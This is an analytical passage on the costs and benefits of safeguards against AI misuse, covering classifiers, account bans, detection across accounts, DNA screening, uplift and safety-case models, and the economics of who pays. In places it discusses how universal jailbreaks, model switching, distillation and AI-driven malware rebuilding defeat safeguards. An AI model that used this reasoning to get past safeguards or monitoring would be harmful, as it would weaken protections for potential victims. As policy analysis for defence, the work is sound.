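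Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that once one company has built a model with a dangerous ability, others will soon be able to build it more cheaply. She calls the time before the ability spreads an adaptation buffer, and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare. This gives safeguards on leading models a purpose even though they can't last. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to have reached a similar view of hacking. Uren (2026), in the newsletter on *Open-Weight Model Advances*, interprets their June warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

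The main objection to relying on outside defences is that many potential victims can't adapt in time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that open models strengthen defence because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers Delangue's argument overstated. He thinks companies should not publish dangerous capabilities, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

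Attackers can also automate their response to downstream defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt it until they no longer did. Each new detection rule used to take such a group days or weeks of work to answer. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted that work back onto defenders. This is less of a problem for a bank that holds a payment, because the thief can't collect the money by rewriting his software.

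In December, UK AISI published a more direct test of the strongest models, using Zero Energy, a simulated company network with careful security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Ordinary good practice stopped the older model but not the newer ones, which suggests that safeguards on the newest models still matter. However, UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra by March or April 2027.

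The release of GLM-5.3 has partly tested the opposite view. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, noting that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins followed, which some called Black October. Lambert still largely holds his view but says he is nervous about it, and he now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software.

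The events of October don't prove either side right. Hacktron reports that researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools on the server of an attacker who broke into 24 firewalls through the PHP flaw, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Open models may have added to the attacks, but so may other improved tools. Defenders also used the same models to find many flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so a rise in disclosures is partly a sign that defenders are preparing.

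Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can prepare before open models catch up. Mozilla can repair hundreds of flaws in a month and send the updates to its users automatically. A hospital with old equipment may need years, so a six-month delay helps it mainly if someone else, such as its software supplier, does the work. Preparations for a new virus would include vaccines and better ventilation, which take far longer than a browser update. The slower the defence, the more a society depends on AI providers' safeguards and on how long developers wait before publishing model weights.

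## Which safeguards are worth their cost against which misuse?

A provider should add a safeguard when the harm it prevents, given the safeguards already in place, exceeds its full cost. Even an accurate classifier can fail this test. In the earlier example, screening cost $10 million but prevented only $7 million of additional harm once detection across accounts was running.

Two safeguards can also be worth buying together when neither is worth buying alone. Suppose a scammer earns $1 from the average letter and pays one cent per request and ten cents per account. If a classifier blocks 95% of requests and the provider bans an account after ten flags, each letter costs the scammer 39 cents. The scam stays profitable, and a scammer who can send more requests does as much harm as before. An identity check that raises the price of an account to $5 is also useless alone, because without a classifier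 no accounts get banned and a few last for months. With both safeguards in place, each letter costs $9.70 and the scam stops. If the classifier costs $10 million a year, the identity check costs $8 million and the scam does $50 million of harm, the two safeguards together prevent that harm for $18 million.

A provider that considered each addition separately would reject both, so it has to compare combinations. Four kinds of safeguard make only 16 combinations, so the arithmetic is easy, but estimating the harm under each combination is much harder.

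### The break-even probability

A safeguard against a rare catastrophe is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by more than the safeguard's yearly cost divided by the harm the catastrophe would do. Suppose a provider spends $10 billion a year on running its models. Screening would cost $2.37 billion a year at the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers, and $100 million at a 1% overhead. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, the more expensive system has to lower its yearly probability by more than 0.237 percentage points (about 1 in 420), and the cheaper one by more than 0.01 points (1 in 10,000).

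These figures exclude the cost of refusals. At half a cent per exchange, $10 billion covers 2 trillion exchanges a year. Anthropic's cheaper system refused 0.05% of traffic, which at that volume would be a billion refusals. If each refused user rephrases the question and loses ten cents' worth of time, refusals add $100 million. At the $5 per wrongful block assumed earlier, they add $5 billion. Both sums are upper limits, because some of those refusals would be correct and the model would have made others without the safeguard.

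| What the provider counts | Yearly cost | Break-even for $100 billion of harm | For $1 trillion | For $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% overhead | $100 million | 0.1 points | 0.01 points | 0.001 points |
| 1% overhead, refusals at 10 cents | $200 million | 0.2 points | 0.02 points | 0.002 points |
| 23.7% overhead | $2.37 billion | 2.37 points | 0.237 points | 0.0237 points |
| 1% overhead, refusals at $5 | $5.1 billion | 5.1 points | 0.51 points | 0.051 points |

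The value of a refusal matters more here than the difference between the old and new classifiers.

Forecasts give a rough idea of whether such reductions are possible. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If we assume each death does $10 million of harm, the epidemic does $1 trillion of harm, and the extra 1.2 percentage points of risk add $12 billion a year in expected harm.

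A later exercise points to a smaller number. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* concerns a trial from mid-2025 of how access to language models affects laboratory skill. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large outbreak in 2028. They expected that a future trial showing a fivefold improvement would go with a doubling of the risk. Doubling a baseline of 0.3% adds 0.3 points, or $3 billion a year, a quarter of the first figure. (The two groups may have had different baselines in mind.)

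The computation a safeguard uses is the best-known quantity in this comparison. The harm done by a refusal, the total risk of misuse, and the share of that risk a particular classifier removes are all guesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, notes that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

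### Turning evasion effort into risk

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate the share of the risk that safeguards remove. The developer first sets a threshold for acceptable expected harm. Experts choose one route to harm and write representative requests for the red-team test described earlier. An "uplift model" then compares three situations: no AI assistant, an unguarded one and a guarded one. In each, the yearly risk is

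R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of time that people invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The guarded assistant's contribution is its own R minus the R with no assistant. (The published formula for the last quantity contains the success curve of the unguarded assistant, apparently a misprint.)

In an example with invented numbers, the safeguards double the time a misuser needs to make the same progress, so the chance of success within 60 days with safeguards equals the chance within 30 days without them.

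| Time invested | Attempts a year | Chance with no assistant | Chance with unguarded assistant | Chance with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80 | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 60 days | 15 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 120 days | 5 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the number of attempts a year by each attempt's chance of success gives 0.004 expected successes a year with no assistant, 0.038 with the unguarded assistant and 0.0065 with the guarded one. If each success does $100 billion of damage, the unguarded assistant adds $3.4 billion of expected harm a year and the guarded one adds $250 million. The safeguards are therefore worth up to $3.15 billion a year.

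The developer releases the assistant only if its contribution is below the threshold, and keeps testing after release. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The developer then organizes this evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that the product's risk stays below the threshold.

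The inputs a, D and p(t) come mostly from expert judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a similar model that also draws on historical cases and the frequency of comparable events. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk.

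But the model can easily overstate the benefit of safeguards, because it assumes that attackers send the same requests in the same order however long the safeguards delay them. If the safeguards in the example quadrupled the time needed, the formula would give 0.0005 successes a year, fewer than with no assistant at all. A real attacker would stop using such a slow tool. In the calculation, the developer should therefore never let the chance of success with safeguards fall below the chance with no assistant.

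Shared jailbreaks are a more serious problem. The safety case requires red-teamers who are more competent on average than individual novices, but once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone's protection depends on the most capable person or program that looked for one. If only one user in 100,000 could find it, a provider with 50 million users would have 500 such people. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, which seems optimistic. More attempts would bring the risk over the threshold in less than three months. And if automation let an attacker finish in days, a one-month grace period would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats an open question.

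The baseline is also hard to choose, because attackers can usually switch to another company's model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of defeating safeguards differs more than a hundredfold between leading models. To measure what its own spending achieves, a provider should subtract the harm that people could do with rival products. But if two companies offer equally capable unguarded assistants, removing either one changes nothing, so each company can truthfully claim to add no risk, even though together they add 0.034 successes a year in the example. A rule that covers all companies therefore shouldn't use this subtraction, although it is right for setting one company's budget.

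A developer could respond to these doubts by using a pessimistic value for every input. Clymer and colleagues warn that the resulting estimate may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

### Three kinds of misuse

The uplift model can also include the other defences. Bans make attacks take longer, detection across accounts stops some attempts early, and defences outside the provider lower the chance of success or the damage. The table ranks all four defences by harm prevented per dollar, regardless of who pays. The rankings depend on the assumptions explained below the table.

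| Safeguard | Rare catastrophic request | Mass scams | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on every exchange | second | last | last |
| Account enforcement | third | third | second |
| Detection across accounts | last | second | first |
| Defences outside the provider | first | first | third |

Under the larger forecast for the catastrophic request, if the $10 billion provider accounts for a quarter of the extra risk, its share is 0.3 percentage points. If its classifier stops half of the attacks, but half of the people it stops succeed with another model, the classifier lowers the probability by 0.075 points. That reduction is worth $750 million, compared with a cost of $200 million if refusals cost ten cents each. Under the smaller forecast, the reduction is worth $188 million, slightly less than the classifier costs.

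Compulsory screening of DNA orders would work against people whichever model they used, if any. If it stopped one attack in five, it would lower the total risk from 1.5% to 1.2%, a reduction worth $3 billion a year. It would also reduce the benefit of the provider's classifier from $750 million to $600 million, but that is still three times the classifier's cost, so both are worth having. Bans mainly help by making it expensive to search for a way past the classifier. Detection across accounts ranks last because one dangerous answer leaves little evidence.

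Making a chemical weapon doesn't require ordering DNA, so the classifier would rank first against that misuse. If an open-weight model matched the leading models in biology, the classifier would prevent almost nothing. If OpenAI is right that attackers need repeated troubleshooting, bans and detection would be much more valuable. If each refusal cost $5, the classifier would not be worth its cost under either forecast.

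Scams look like ordinary correspondence, so a classifier has to send far more traffic to its expensive second stage. If it escalates 30% of exchanges, the overhead is 5.4%, or $540 million for this provider. Suppose scammers who use its models take $300 million a year from their victims. Screening would then cost more than the victims lose, even if it stopped every scam. Grouping a 1% sample of conversations by content, at the price Anthropic gives for Clio, would cost about $1 million, and a hundred investigators at $100,000 each would cost another $10 million. Together they would pay for themselves by preventing 4% of the losses. The investigators' findings cost scammers money through bans, but bans do little while a new account costs ten cents.

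Banks' checks on payments rank first because they work no matter who or what wrote the message. They would rank lower if victims paid mostly in cryptocurrency, which need not pass through a bank. The classifier would rank higher if a probe could recognise scams while escalating only 1% of traffic. The overhead would then be 0.18%, or $18 million, and the classifier would pay for itself if it prevented 6% of the losses. Such a probe would probably miss some large frauds, though, because the dating-app personas' messages looked harmless.

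Copying a model is cheap compared with what the copy is worth. Assuming five cents per exchange and $5 per account, the 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would have cost about $920,000. If we also assume that the copied ability was worth $50 million to the labs copying it, a classifier that blocked half of their requests would raise their bill to less than $2 million and deter none of them. To make copying cost about as much as it was worth, the classifier would have to block about 98% of their requests, which look much like an ordinary customer's.

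Detection across accounts can instead limit the number of exchanges. If the provider closed every network after a million exchanges, a lab that needed 16 million would have to find 16 networks with nothing traceable in common, and it may not be able to get those quickly with money alone. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* lists the measures Anthropic adopted in February, including classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting, stricter account verification and sharing technical indicators with other companies. It also lists changes that make Claude's outputs less useful for training. The copying still grew over the summer, so ranking first in this column doesn't mean detection was enough.

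A classifier would rank much higher if the companies copying a model relied on a recognisable kind of request, such as one that extracts the model's reasoning. Legal penalties or export controls could move outside defences to first place, but only if they hurt those companies.

### How much should a company spend on security?

The best-known answer to this question comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a company with a set of information to protect, such as a customer list. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, and L the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The expected loss is then vL. After the company spends z, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

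[v − S(z, v)]L − z

A company should keep spending on security until another dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar achieves less than the one before. They study two families of functions for the probability S of a breach after spending z, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where v is the probability with no spending, and α and β measure how productive the spending is. If a breach would lose the company L, the best z for both families is always below vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss with no spending.

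The bound is easiest to derive when each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that S = v × e^(−az). The best investment is then ln(k)/a, where k = avL. This is a fraction ln(k)/k of the expected loss, which is never more than 1/e. The first family approaches this exponential form when β is large.

The best share of expected loss to spend is often well below the bound. With the first family, β = 1, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, a company whose information is completely exposed should spend $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss. It should spend about $41,000, or 21%, if attacks succeed half the time, and nothing if they succeed a quarter of the time. With the second family and the same α and L, it should spend nothing if attacks succeed less than about 10% of the time or more than about 70% of the time. In the second family, very exposed information is too expensive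 to protect. Similarly, a classifier achieves little when an open-weight model offers the same ability.

The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb taught, described the model as "at least partially confirmed" by empirical tests. But the 37% limit isn't a general law, because later research found other plausible functions for which the best investment is half of the expected loss or more.

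The Gordon-Loeb model fits catastrophic misuse badly, and Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets. They assume a risk-neutral company, which would treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. They also assume no new fixed costs, but a provider has to build and test a classifier before it can block anything. A company that must buy a whole system or none may reasonably spend more than 37% of the expected loss.

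Most importantly, L covers only the company's own loss. Suppose the $1 trillion epidemic would cost the provider $50 billion in lawsuits and lost business. If the annual probability is 0.3%, the provider's expected loss is $150 million a year, and the bound limits its optimal investment to $55 million. Counting the full $1 trillion, society's expected loss is $3 billion a year and the limit is $1.1 billion.

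### Who pays and who benefits

The provider's classifier prevents $750 million of expected harm, but only $37.5 million of that would fall on the provider, which pays $100 million for the computation alone. A provider that considered only its own losses would not pay for the classifier. Scams are similar, since the victims lose the money. With distillation, the provider loses sales to the copy, so it has a good reason to pay for protection even if no rule requires it.

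Competition makes the shortfall worse. A rival that skips the classifier saves $100 million a year and can offer lower prices and fewer refusals. It also attracts some of the attackers the careful provider turns away. In the example, half the people the classifier stopped succeeded elsewhere. If every provider had an equally strong classifier and no open-weight model were good enough to use instead, those people would fail too, and the classifier would prevent $1.5 billion of harm instead of $750 million. A rule that binds every provider therefore removes the careful company's disadvantage and makes its safeguard more effective.

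OpenAI acknowledges in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that a rival might release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk. To avoid a race to the bottom, it promises to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information that validates the claim. This would prevent OpenAI from copying a careless rival, but if the rival blocked 20% of attacks, OpenAI could keep this promise by blocking 25%.

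A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the safeguards on leading models in the United States as mostly voluntary, and says that DNA screening rules don't bind the whole private market. So two of the most valuable defences against a biological catastrophe still depend largely on companies that would suffer only a small part of the harm. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, says that some developers let outside evaluators test their models for dangerous biological abilities, but nobody has to act on what the evaluators find. SecureBio proposes requiring such tests for any model the federal government buys or deploys, and protecting developers from liability if they submit to testing and fix the problems.

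The liability proposal would remove the threat of lawsuits, which is part of the $50 billion the provider stands to lose, so it would weaken the provider's own reason to spend on safeguards. But that reason was already too weak, since even the full $50 billion justified spending only $37.5 million. The proposal might benefit the public if the provider had to run a $200 million classifier to get protection, but the public would be worse off if a cursory test were enough.

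Britain corrected a similar mismatch in banking by making payment firms refund most victims of transfer fraud. Copying that rule for AI would be hard. A bank can identify the transfer, but if an attacker used three companies' models and a textbook, a court would struggle to say which company should pay.

### Checking some exchanges more closely than others

A provider could also spend less by screening selectively. Cascades already do this, and their first stage can use so little computation that exempting some traffic from it would save hardly any. A provider would save more by choosing where to run computationally heavy checks, keep logs or tolerate false alarms.

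Selecting which exchanges to check by topic eases the base-rate problem. Suppose one in 1,000 exchanges about making viruses more transmissible is harmful, compared with one in ten million overall. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, about two-thirds of its flags on that topic would be correct, compared with one in 5,300 across all exchanges. But honest virologists' questions resemble the harmful ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless exchanges on that topic, only one flag in 54 would be correct. Selecting by topic also misses tasks that an attacker has split into innocent-looking pieces, and it does little against scams, which have no distinctive subject.

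Another option is to screen only the models that can do serious harm. Suppose 60% of the $10 billion is spent on small models that are no better than open-weight ones. At a 1% overhead, leaving them unscreened saves $60 million a year. This is worthwhile if it raises the yearly probability of the $1 trillion catastrophe by less than 0.006 percentage points. The bird flu case, in which Anthropic estimated that weaker models gave mainly clerical help, somewhat supports screening models according to their capability. The provider would have to keep testing the exempt models, because better tools can make an old model more dangerous.

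Checking only the riskier users saves the most when the check is expensive. Suppose new and unverified accounts send 10% of the traffic and 80% of the misuse. Running the system with a 23.7% overhead on only those accounts would cost $237 million, compared with $2.37 billion for all traffic. Attackers would then look for accounts outside the screened group. If an established account costs $50 rather than $5, the extra $45 would do little to deter someone who wants a single dangerous answer. Random checks on the trusted traffic can deter heavier users, but they would usually miss a person who sends one request.

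Somebody also has to decide who deserves trust. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the American engineering-biology consortium EBRC, discusses managed access to specialised AI tools for biology. It argues that developers first need security experts to specify the threats, because otherwise it is unclear which tools merit restrictions, who should manage them and who should get access. EBRC would give the job to a task force of several federal agencies or to a new central agency. It also warns that restrictions would hinder developers who want to improve the tools.

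Screening for weapons of mass destruction is now cheap enough that there is little reason to exempt anyone from it. With a 1% overhead, exempting the trusted 90% of traffic would save at most $90 million a year in computation. The exemption would be a mistake if it raised the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.009 percentage points, and an attacker could need only one stolen key to a trusted account. Trusted scientists still need fewer refusals, so the provider can raise the threshold for blocking their exchanges while continuing to screen them.
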